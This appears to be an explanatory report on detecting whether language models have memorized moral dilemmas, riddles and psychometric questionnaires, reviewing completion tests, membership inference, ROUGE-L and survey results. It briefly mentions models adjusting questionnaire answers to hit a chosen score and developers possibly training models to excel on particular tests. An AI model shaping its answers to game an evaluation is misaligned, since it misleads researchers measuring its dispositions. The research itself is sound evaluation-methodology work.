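# Testing whether language models have memorized moral dilemmas and value questionnaires

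## What a model can know about a dilemma or a questionnaire

Large language models generate text by predicting what comes next, an ability they acquire from enormous collections of writing, much of which their developers copy from the public web. Researchers give these models moral dilemmas, personality inventories and value questionnaires, and conclude from the answers that a model is agreeable, say, or that it would sacrifice one person to save five. Psychologists and philosophers wrote most of these tests for people, and most are easy to find online, so a model's training text may well have included them.

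That makes the answers hard to interpret. If a model answers that it would divert a runaway trolley, the answer may come from a disposition, a tendency that would also govern its choices in situations nobody has written about, or from recall of what people usually say about trolleys. Recall is a real possibility. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify from a single statement that it came from a ten-item personality test and measured extraversion.

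*Contamination* is exposure to test material that may affect what the test measures. A model that trained on a mathematics test scores suspiciously well on it and then does worse on fresh problems. Value items have no right answers, so no score for openness or loyalty is suspiciously high. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cases where only the question leaked into the training text from cases where the correct answer leaked with it. For a personality statement, the closest equivalent of a leaked answer is the scoring key, or perhaps the profile that a reader of the scientific literature would expect, and a model could reproduce either without any score looking odd. *R.U.Psycho* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies may have trained their models explicitly to do well on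 particular questionnaires.

### Four questionnaires with fixed texts

An *item* is one question, statement or dilemma that a researcher gives a model, and a *questionnaire* is a fixed set of items with scoring rules. Researchers repeatedly use four questionnaires to study language models.

The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism with 44 short phrases that complete the stem "I see myself as someone who". Respondents rate each phrase from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Sixteen phrases are reverse-scored. For example, a rating of 5 on item 6, "Is reserved", counts as 1 towards extraversion. A public handout, *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, contains the numbered phrases and the scale. Directly below them is the scoring key, which lists the item numbers for each trait and puts an R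 after the reversed ones.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which originally distinguished ten values, including security, power and benevolence. Each of its 40 items describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" as an example of a conformity portrait. The repository includes the questionnaire in 36 language versions, with instructions for coding the answers.

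The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) covers five areas of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. The self-scoring sheet, Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), has 32 items answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, and half ask how much the respondent agrees with a statement. Two items only check whether people are paying attention and don't count toward the score; one of them asks whether it matters morally that someone was good at math. Below the scoring grid, the sheet lists the average scores of politically moderate Americans, which range from 20.5 out of 30 on fairness to 12.6 on purity, and notes how liberals and conservatives differ from them.

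The Short Dark Triad (SD-3) has 27 statements, nine each for Machiavellianism (roughly, cynical and calculating manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5.

Each of these instruments has fixed wording, numbering and scoring, so a researcher can test whether a model can produce item 17 or give the correct points for item 35. It is much less clear how often each instrument appears in training text. As a rough guide to visibility, Han and colleagues looked up how often other papers had cited a main paper on each one, as of 2025. They found 12,560 citations for the BFI, 7,087 for the PVQ, 4,226 for the MFQ and 3,369 for the SD-3. The BFI figure is for the paper on its ten-item version. All four figures count papers that cite an instrument, not pages that print its items.

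### A dilemma with no single text

The trolley problem can be traced to Foot (1967), but it has no standard wording. Foot introduced it almost in passing in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, while discussing whether intending a death differs morally from merely foreseeing it. In one case, a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compared the judge with a pilot who must decide whether to steer a crashing airplane towards a less inhabited area. To bring the parallel closer, Foot then replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, and asked why the judge may not reason the same way. Foot's answer was that the driver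 must choose between two injuries and should do the smaller, while the judge would be inflicting an injury in order to bring aid.

A model trained on *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) was trained on a family of dilemmas, with a verdict and an argument attached to each. The article changes the tram to a trolley, whose brakes fail on a track through a steep valley with a spur leading off to the right. Thomson asked whether it is morally permissible for the driver to turn the trolley and reported that everybody said yes. Everybody said no when the question was whether a surgeon may cut up one healthy visitor for organs to save five patients. Thomson then gave the trolley decision to a passer-by at a switch, who by doing nothing would kill nobody and only let five people die. If the passer-by may also turn the trolley, then killing one cannot be worse than letting five die, and the surgeon's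 case needs another explanation. In a further version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the body of the one man on it stops the trolley.

Later writers mostly kept the structure and changed the words. The Ethics Centre's popular explanation credits Foot with a trolley "barrelling down the tracks towards five workers", but the phrase is not hers. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, has a train hurtling down a track and describes the dilemma as a runaway meme. Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* describes a study in which participants could pull a lever to send the trolley onto a spur where one worker is stuck. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) counted at least 136 behavioral-science papers since 2000 that discuss trolley problems, 65 of them with original studies.

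Some of these changes alter the question as well as the style. Thomson asks what is permissible, while other versions ask what one ought to do or what the reader would do. *Permissible* is a weaker word than *ought*, and in the experiments in *It's not right but it's permitted*, people's answers changed with the term used to ask for a moral judgment. *Revisiting External Validity*, by Bauman's group, makes the related criticism that trolley variants usually differ in several ways at once.

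This complicates any comparison of a model's output with "the original". A model might reproduce the Ethics Centre's version word for word and still fail a comparison with Foot's. It might also blend many retellings into a fluent version that matches none of them.

### Five things a model may have learned

Asking whether a model has memorized the trolley problem or the BFI combines several questions, because training could have given it at least five different kinds of knowledge about either one.

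One is the exact wording: that item 15 of the BFI reads "Is ingenious, a deep thinker", for instance.

A model can also learn a questionnaire's scoring key. Part of any key is common sense, since anyone who understands English can place "Is talkative" under extraversion. Other parts are harder to guess. For example, the BFI counts "Prefers work that is routine" against openness, though the item seems to be about conscientiousness. A model that gets such items right has learned something about the instrument or the theory behind it.

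Published results are a third kind of knowledge a model can have. The MFQ sheet, for example, gives average scores. For dilemmas, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covers 1785 English-speaking philosophers. On the switch case, PhilPapers' *Trolley problem* page reports that 63.42% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13.31% towards not switching. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. PhilPapers' *Footbridge* results show that 21.95% favored pushing him and 56.03% opposed it. A model that has learned these figures could answer like a typical philosopher without weighing the considerations on either side.

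The usual answer and the arguments for it are distinct from the statistics. Thousands of pages explain why one should divert the trolley but not push the man, citing reasons such as the difference between using a person as a means and foreseeing a death. A model can learn this pattern from pages that have almost no sentences in common.

Finally, a model can recognize the genre. A story with five people on one side, one on the other, certain death either way and no third option is recognizably a philosopher's dilemma, even without a trolley, and a list of statements with a five-point scale is recognizably a personality test. It is hard to escape the genre by changing the story. Schelb and colleagues sensibly tested whether models would stay consistent by rewriting the trolley problem as an airplane crash, but Foot's paper already included an airplane that may crash into more people or fewer,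 one sentence before the tram.

The tests that researchers use reach different parts of this list.

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Completion test | Gives the start or the name of an item and looks for the original words | Exact wording |
| Order test | Checks whether the model favors the published order of options or items | Wording and layout of one particular published version |
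| Token-probability scores and membership inference | Measures how predictable the model finds a text and infers whether it was in the training data | Exposure to one particular text |
| Scoring questions | Asks which trait an item measures or how many points an answer earns | Scoring key, mixed with ordinary understanding |
| Rewording | Changes the words or the story and compares the answers | Dependence on the familiar wording; the usual answer and the genre only indirectly |

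Most of these tests check whether a model has memorized wording. That is reasonable for the four questionnaires, but for a famous dilemma, wording is probably the least important item on the list, because the usual answer can shape a model's reply even if the model hasn't memorized any sentence exactly. Rewording comes closest to testing for knowledge of the usual answer, but an answer that stays the same after rewording could equally well come from a stable disposition or a well-learned usual answer. None of the tests in the table covers published results, so a researcher would have to ask the model for the figures directly.

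### Exposure, memorization and effect

Three claims about a model and an item are easy to confuse. *Exposure* means the item, or a close variant of it, occurred in the model's training text. *Memorization* means the model retains wording or scoring from the item that it could not produce from general knowledge of language and the subject. An *effect on answers* means the model would have answered differently without the exposure.

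Exposure does not entail memorization. The BFI stands on open web pages of the sort that training sets draw on, so the training text of a large model very likely contained it. Yet when Han and colleagues blanked out the key word in each BFI item, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B restored it in only about 23% of cases. (Exposure is an inference here, since Meta has not released the training text.)

Memorizing a test does not necessarily change a model's score. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) cites an experiment by Magar and Schwartz in which models did not always use the test data they had memorized. Whether they did depended on the model's size, the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model) and when in training the data appeared. GPT-3's developers searched its training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in benchmarks.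 Ravaut and colleagues report that some benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia were almost entirely contaminated, but scores on contaminated and clean questions mostly differed little. Memorization should raise scores on ability tests like these, but it could push the score on a value questionnaire either way, which makes an effect harder to detect.

A model may also have learned the usual answer to a dilemma even if it cannot recite the dilemma. For example, a model that cannot recite a line of Foot or Thomson may still choose to divert the trolley because that recommendation appeared so often in its training text.

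Even exposure is hard to define for very short items. No phrase in the BFI is longer than seven words, so a search for 13-word overlaps cannot find one that appears on its own. A search for "is talkative" would return many sentences that have nothing to do with personality tests. A model has presumably been exposed to that item only if its training data contains the phrase as a test item, next to its stem, its neighboring items or its score.

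### Terms for reading the tests

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Token loss* measures how improbable the actual next token was under the model, and is usually calculated as the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Low loss means that the text was easy to predict, either because the model had memorized it or because it follows ordinary English patterns. For example, any competent model can easily predict "who" after "I see myself as someone".

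Training usually happens in two stages. The first produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on judgments of which replies are better, producing a *chat-tuned model*, the kind most people use. A base model given the first half of an item will try to continue it. A chat-tuned model may instead comment on the item, decline to recite it, or add explanations and disclaimers, as Schelb and colleagues found when they collected questionnaire answers. So when a chat-tuned model fails to reproduce an item, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't memorized the item than the same failure in a base model.

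Access also limits which tests a researcher can use. Ravaut and colleagues call access *white-box* when the researcher has the model itself, *gray-box* when only the token probabilities are available, and *black-box* when only the output text is available. Measuring token loss requires at least gray-box access, which many commercial services do not offer.

Many tests score each text by how much it looks like training data. To find out whether the score works, researchers need some texts that were in the training data (*members*) and some that were not (*non-members*). The *AUC* ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1.0 means that every member scores higher than every non-member.

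To turn a test's score into a yes-or-no result, someone has to choose a cutoff. Suppose that, at a given cutoff, a test flags 30 of 100 items that were in a model's training text and 5 of 100 that were not. Its *sensitivity*, the share of exposed items it flags, is 30%, and its *specificity*, the share of unexposed items it does not flag, is 95%. A lower cutoff would catch more of the exposed items but also cause more false alarms. The 70 items that were in the training text but that the test missed are *false negatives*.

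## Asking a model to continue the exact wording

The most direct way to find out whether a model has memorized an item is to give it the beginning and check whether it produces the rest. This kind of completion test has four steps:

1. Cut the text at a fixed point, for example after 40% of its words. The part before the cut is the *prefix*.
2. Give the model the prefix. If the model is chat-tuned, add an instruction to continue the original word for word and write nothing else.
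3. Let the model generate a continuation. Researchers usually switch off random sampling, so that the model picks the most probable token at every step.
4. Compare the continuation with the real remainder of the text.

The strictest comparison is *exact match*, which requires the model's continuation to be identical to the original, sometimes ignoring capitals and punctuation. *ROUGE-L* uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The usual version doubles the length of that sequence and divides by the combined length of the two texts, so identical texts score 1 and texts with no words in common score 0. *Edit distance* is the number of words or tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, so a lower number means a closer match. Researchers often divide it by the length of the longer text.

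### Which words are evidence of recall

Suppose a web page contains this version of the trolley problem:

> A runaway trolley is heading towards five workers who cannot hear it coming. You are standing beside a rusted lever. If you pull it, the trolley will swing onto a siding, where it will kill a lone painter who is touching up a signal box. Should you pull the lever?

The text has 50 words, so a 40% prefix ends at "rusted lever" and leaves 30 words for the model to produce. A model that was not trained on this page, but was trained on many trolley problems, might continue with "If you pull it, the trolley will switch to another track, where it will kill one worker. Should you pull the lever?"

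That continuation isn't an exact match, and its edit distance is 17 words, or 57% of the length of the real remainder. But its 22 words share a sequence of 14 with the original, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 14 / (22 + 30), or 0.54. The model has recalled nothing from the page, even though this score looks like partial recall. All 14 words can be guessed from the prefix and the genre, because pulling the lever sends the trolley somewhere else, somebody dies there, and the reader has to choose.

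If a model produced the phrase "a lone painter is touching up a signal box", it would be good evidence of recall even if the rest of the continuation were wrong, because nothing in the prefix or the genre leads to a painter. The steep valley and the spur leading off to the right would be similar evidence for Thomson's article. It therefore makes sense to mark the distinctive words of a dilemma before running the test and to score them separately.

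The position of the cut also matters. With an 80% prefix, the model would only have to produce "box and will be killed. Should you pull the lever?", most of which is easy to guess.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on mathematics problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used public benchmark. The model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newly released problems, neither model completed any problem exactly from the first 40% or 60%, but each completed 5% of them from the first 80%. The Qwen model's ROUGE-L on these problems rose from about 0.30 with the shortest prefix to 0.43 with the longest. A capable model that is only guessing well should score in that range.

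### Naming the source, and sampling many times

An early variant names the source in the prompt. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a "guided instruction". They named the dataset and the part of it containing the example, gave the beginning of the example and its label if it had one, and asked the model to finish it exactly as in the dataset. They also used a "general instruction", which asked for a continuation without naming the dataset. In one example from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a dog chases a cat up a tree and "It waited at the top". GPT-4 produced the original second sentence, "The cat waited at the top.", when given the guided instruction, but wrote a longer paraphrase when given the general one.

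Golchin and Surdeanu argued that only contamination can explain such an improvement, since the two prompts differ only in the dataset's name. This doesn't seem to follow, because the name also conveys the dataset's style. In the WNLI example, the second sentence replaces "It" with "The cat", and a model that has learned how WNLI pairs are built could make that substitution without having trained on the pair. Similarly, a prompt that names the BFI tends to elicit short phrases about personality, some of which will resemble real questionnaire items.

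For their better-performing method, Golchin and Surdeanu drew ten examples from each part of seven datasets and had GPT-4 judge the completions. They labeled a part as contaminated if GPT-4 found at least one exact match or two near-exact ones. The labels agreed with those of human experts in 27 of 28 cases, but the experts had applied the same rule to the completions, so this mostly shows that GPT-4 can recognize a match. In a more informative check, they deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and the method then found at least one exact copy from each. One copy in ten may be enough to show that a dataset leaked, but it doesn't show whether the model has memorized any of the other nine examples, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to know about one particular dilemma.

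A single continuation can also miss wording that the model would produce on another attempt. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, therefore sampled 50 or 100 continuations of each text. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Their "n-gram coverage attack" works as follows:

1. Give the model the first half of the text and sample many continuations, with randomness switched on.
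2. For each continuation, calculate its *coverage*: the share of the real remainder that lies inside runs of at least some minimum length that also occur in the continuation.
3. Combine the coverages into one score, for instance by keeping the highest, and classify the text as a member if the score exceeds a cutoff.

In the trolley example, if only runs of at least five matching words count, the guessed continuation covers the first seven and last five of the remainder's 30 words. Its coverage is 12/30, or 40%, again without any recall of the page.

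The attack worked well on 512-word passages from books, half of them famous and half published after the models' training. Coverage separated the two groups with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.84 when Hallinan and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024. The old and new articles also differ in subject, which may make them easier to tell apart, so the researchers built a harder set that pairs old and recent versions of the same article summaries. GPT-4's AUC fell to 0.57 on this set. This test is closer to the case of a famous dilemma, which appears on the web in many versions.

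### Thirty riddles

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a completion test on texts much closer to a moral dilemma: short, popular and often retold. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and gave nine models the first 40% of the words of each, with the instruction to continue "exactly as the original riddle goes, word for word". Each model had one attempt per riddle, with random sampling switched off wherever the model allowed it. (GPT-5.4 refused on four riddles, and the researchers repeated the request until it complied.)

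They chose the 40% cut after piloting several lengths. The first 20% of a riddle is often too short to identify the riddle. At 60%, the rest is short and consists largely of a stock closing question such as "How is that possible?", which a model can supply from knowledge of the genre.

The researchers counted a completion as near-verbatim if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.8. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles. Qwen3.5 397B reproduced only one of the 30 (3%), though it closely paraphrased many others. Exact matches were rarer, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced them for 23% of the riddles, while two of the models produced none.

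| Model | Mean ROUGE-L | Near-verbatim | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.57 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.48 | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
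| GPT-5.4 | 0.44 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Completion rates varied as much between riddles as between models. All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo). Six completed a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). No model completed certain other riddles. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the test identifies which riddles are contaminated.

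That is reasonable for the riddles that models completed. It is less convincing for the rest, because 40% of a short text can be too little to identify it. One of the 30 riddles is "What do you call a fly without wings?" Its first 40% is about three words, "What do you", and even a model that had memorized the riddle could not tell from them which one the researchers meant. Questionnaire items have the same problem. The BFI item "Is ingenious, a deep thinker" would be cut to "Is ingenious", which is why studies of questionnaires tend to ask for items by questionnaire name and number instead.

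The study also had no comparison group of riddles written after the models' training. The 0.8 threshold is strict enough that guessing alone probably explains few of the near-verbatim completions. The mean ROUGE-L scores are harder to interpret, because the guessed trolley continuation above would score within their range.

### What recall did to the answers

The study's main purpose was to find out whether models solve riddles or remember the solutions. For each riddle, the researchers wrote a nearly identical version with no trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that the horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday follows Sunday.

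Each model answered all 60 texts ten times. On average, the models answered 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered riddles correctly, and all nine did worse on the altered set. A hundred human participants did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the riddle still contained a trick.

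Fascendini and colleagues then found that models which reproduced more riddles near-verbatim in the completion test were also more accurate on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. On its own this doesn't prove much, since a more capable model might be better at both reciting and solving riddles.

A second, more telling analysis looked at individual riddles, allowing for some models doing better overall and some riddles being easier. When a model's ROUGE-L on a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84), but its odds of solving the altered twin were only 0.76 times as high (0.64 to 0.90). If a model had an even chance of solving each version, this increase in ROUGE-L would correspond to a chance of about 59% on the original and 43% on the twin. Recall of the old solution explains these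 opposite effects well, while general ability can't easily explain them because it ought to help with both versions.

The link between reciting a riddle and solving it is still a correlation. A riddle that a model can recite is usually discussed on many pages, and the model may have learned the solution from those discussions without using the memorized wording. For moral dilemmas, it matters little in practice which source the model learned from, because the familiar text triggers the familiar answer either way.

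Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86.0% of the altered ones, compared with 34.6% for Claude. So memorizing a text need not determine how a model responds to a variant of it. The study ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, and the gap might be smaller with it. Researchers can detect a misapplied memory in an altered riddle because the model's answer is wrong, but with a reworded trolley problem they can only check whether the verdict changes.

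### Completing text that was not in the training data

A successful completion can be a false positive. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tests a common definition of membership, under which a text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with some text in the training data. A larger *n* makes this definition stricter. Any shared run of five tokens is enough when *n* is 5, while only an identical copy counts when *n* is the length of the whole text.

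The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them, and identified the sequences for which it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

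When they deleted only identical copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences. They then deleted every 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with any of the sequences, which removed about 31% of the training data. About 1% of the completions still remained.

Liu and colleagues found two explanations. Many of the surviving sequences had near-duplicates in the data. One came from a genealogy site that repeats the same questions about the family crest and coat of arms for every surname, so deleting the page for one surname left the wording intact on the others. As the deletion became stricter, the surviving sequences were increasingly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a text.

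In a further experiment, the researchers produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article about the Olympics, and made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. Some copies had random tokens inserted at regular intervals and others had randomly switched capitals, so that no copy shared an n-gram with the original. After brief additional training on the copies, several models could reproduce the originals word for word. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced one of the texts when half the tokens in its copies were random. Training on short pieces of a text surrounded by random tokens mostly failed to produce the effect.

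How much this weakens the completion test depends on what the test is used to show. This report counts training on close variants of an item as exposure, so the test flagged the genealogy pages and the garbled copies correctly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Liu's group in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, arguing that near-duplicates are effectively members of the training set because the model did train on the content. But a completion can't show which page the wording came from. A model that recites Thomson's description of the steep valley may have trained on the article, on a lecture handout that quotes it, or on both.

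The Roman numerals are a more serious problem, because a model that continues them has memorized nothing specific. Questionnaires contain similar sequences, such as a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", and a model that continues one correctly has only continued a pattern.

### Comparing with text the model cannot have memorized

Cooper and colleagues argue that to separate recall from good guessing, researchers have to run the same test on comparable texts that were not in the training data. Their most extreme illustration is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The chat-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, correctly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from outside it, so the first figure is not evidence of recall.

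They found the same problem in ordinary completion tests. They gave the base version of the model 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from 5,000 passages in entries created after the training cutoff. When the model had to produce only the next ten tokens, it exactly matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which is the false-positive rate. When it had to produce 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Longer continuations produce fewer matches, but each match is much stronger evidence of memorization.

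Cooper and colleagues describe 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the field's standard minimum length, which is far longer than any BFI phrase. A paragraph-length trolley text can reach that length, but only if we count its predictable words as well as its distinctive ones.

The comparison can be made precise. Suppose a researcher has scores for *N* texts that the model cannot have memorized, the *controls*, and a score for the item in question. Then

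*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the item) / (*N* + 1).

A small *p* means hardly any control is as easy for the model to produce as the item. If the researcher claims memorization only when *p* is at most 0.01, the chance of wrongly claiming it for an item that wasn't in the training data is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only if the controls are comparable to the item in source, style, length and anything else that affects the score. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of controls, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 controls. For a trolley problem, that would mean writing 99 new trolley texts, each with its own equivalent of the painter and the signal box.

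Perfect controls may not exist. Cooper's group points out that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story. The same problem applies to Foot's tram case. The group thinks researchers can still use looser controls if they describe them and qualify their claims accordingly.

Even when a sentence is famous, a test for memorization needs a comparison with text the model can't have seen. Cooper and colleagues re-examined a method that searches for an artificial prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. The method counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly loosened criterion for success, it worked on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." It also worked for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the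 model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, although the model may well have done so.

A failed completion is not evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because a model doesn't memorize everything it trains on and won't reliably produce everything it has memorized. Cooper's group illustrates both points with books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. For each book, they used a more recent one by the same author as a control. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any passage of the author's own prose in the control.

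The researchers found practically no memorization of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, although the model had trained on it. Passages that cleared the threshold made up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages that the model would almost certainly produce word for word within 100,000 attempts made up only 12.3%. Some of the others were far more probable than comparable new prose but still extremely unlikely to appear. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

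## Surveys of what models recall from personality and value questionnaires

Most questionnaire items are too short for a completion test, so researchers have asked models to recite items by name and number, fill in a single blanked-out word, or answer questions about the scoring.

Han and colleagues combined all three approaches to test 21 models on the BFI-44, PVQ-40, MFQ and SD-3. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM), and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 "exhibit strong contamination", meaning that models have memorized items and can adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. Their results support the claim about memorized items for a few models, above all GPT-5. For most of the others, the results are hard to distinguish from what a good reader could do without having seen the questionnaire.

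### Five tasks, and what a model could score without memory

| Task | What the prompt supplies | Measure | Score without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by number | Questionnaire name and item number | Similarity to the real item (1 is the maximum) | 0.32 for a generic description of the trait |
| Masked keyword | The item with its key word blanked out | Share of words restored | Near 0 for a random word, unknown for a sensible guess |
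| Item-to-trait mapping | The item, the questionnaire's name and a list of its traits | F1 (1 is the maximum) | About 0.10 (PVQ), 0.20 (BFI, MFQ) or 0.33 (SD-3) for a random choice |
| Option scoring | The item, its trait and the answer options | Average error in points | 1.6 on a five-point scale, 1.9 on a six-point scale, for random numbers |
| Hitting a target score | The item, its trait, the answer options and a target | Average error in points | 1.7 on a five-point scale for a random choice |

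The similarity in the first row is a *cosine similarity*. A separate program turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A paraphrase can score well, so this tests whether the model recalls the content of an item more than its exact words.

For the masked-keyword task, a psychology expert chose the most informative word in each item. *F1* combines the share of items the model assigned to a trait that belong to it with the share of the trait's items that the model found. Han and colleagues calculated F1 for each trait and averaged the results. In the last task, they asked the model for the answer that would earn the lowest, middle or highest score on an item.

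The chance levels in the last three rows follow from the number of traits or answer options. A model that has never seen a questionnaire can still beat chance by understanding its wording.

The averages over all 21 models were as follows:

| Questionnaire | Similarity, recall by number | Keywords restored | Item-to-trait F1 | Option-scoring error | Target-score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.36 | 34% | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
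| PVQ-40 | 0.37 | 57% | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| MFQ | 0.17 | 35% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SD-3 | 0.24 | 31% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

### Recall by name and number

The overall average similarity was 0.31 (the mean of the four averages in the table is slightly lower). A generic description of the trait that an item measures scored 0.32 on the same scale. So when asked for a specific item, such as item 17 of the BFI, the average model came no closer to the real item than such a description does. On this measure, the survey gives no sign that a typical model has memorized the questionnaires.

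GPT-5 was different, with a similarity of 0.67 on the BFI-44. Han and colleagues also graded the replies for similarity on a six-point scale. GPT-5 averaged 5.74 on the same questionnaire, while 16 of the 21 models stayed below 2. Within the GPT-5 family, the grade rose with size, from 1.90 for the smallest model to 3.07 for the middle one and 5.74 for the largest. GPT-5's result is the clearest evidence of memorization in the survey, because a model can predict that a personality test will ask about talkativeness but not which of the 44 positions that item has.

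The stem may be one reason that near-perfect replies have a similarity of only 0.67. If a model writes "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and the reference text is just "Is talkative", or the other way round, a reader would call them the same item, but their embeddings differ.

The stem may also have distorted an earlier result. The first version of Han and colleagues' paper (October 2025, revised January 2026) measured recall by edit distance, counted in characters and divided by the average item length. Adding or dropping the stem raises the edit distance by 28 characters, which is longer than many BFI phrases. GPT-5's score of 0.83 on the BFI-44 looks like a failure to recall anything, but it may partly reflect the stem.

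Refusals distorted the edit distances even more. An explanation of why the model won't reproduce a copyrighted test is many times longer than a BFI phrase, and every extra character counted as an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore had an average distance of 13.51 on the SD-3, more than ten times what an unrelated phrase would score. The revision replaced the edit distance with the similarity measure and reported refusals separately.

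But some of the new scores are based on very few replies because the models refused most requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similarity of 0.95 on the MFQ, but it refused 96.9% of the requests, leaving three replies out of 96 (32 items, each requested three times). Qwen3 14B refused 97.2% of requests for SD-3 items, and its similarity of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of ±1.39, which is wider than the range of possible values.

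### Filling in the missing word

The keyword task does not require an item number, and models rarely have a reason to refuse it. GPT-5 again did best, restoring 79% of the keywords across the four questionnaires, compared with an average of roughly 40% for all models.

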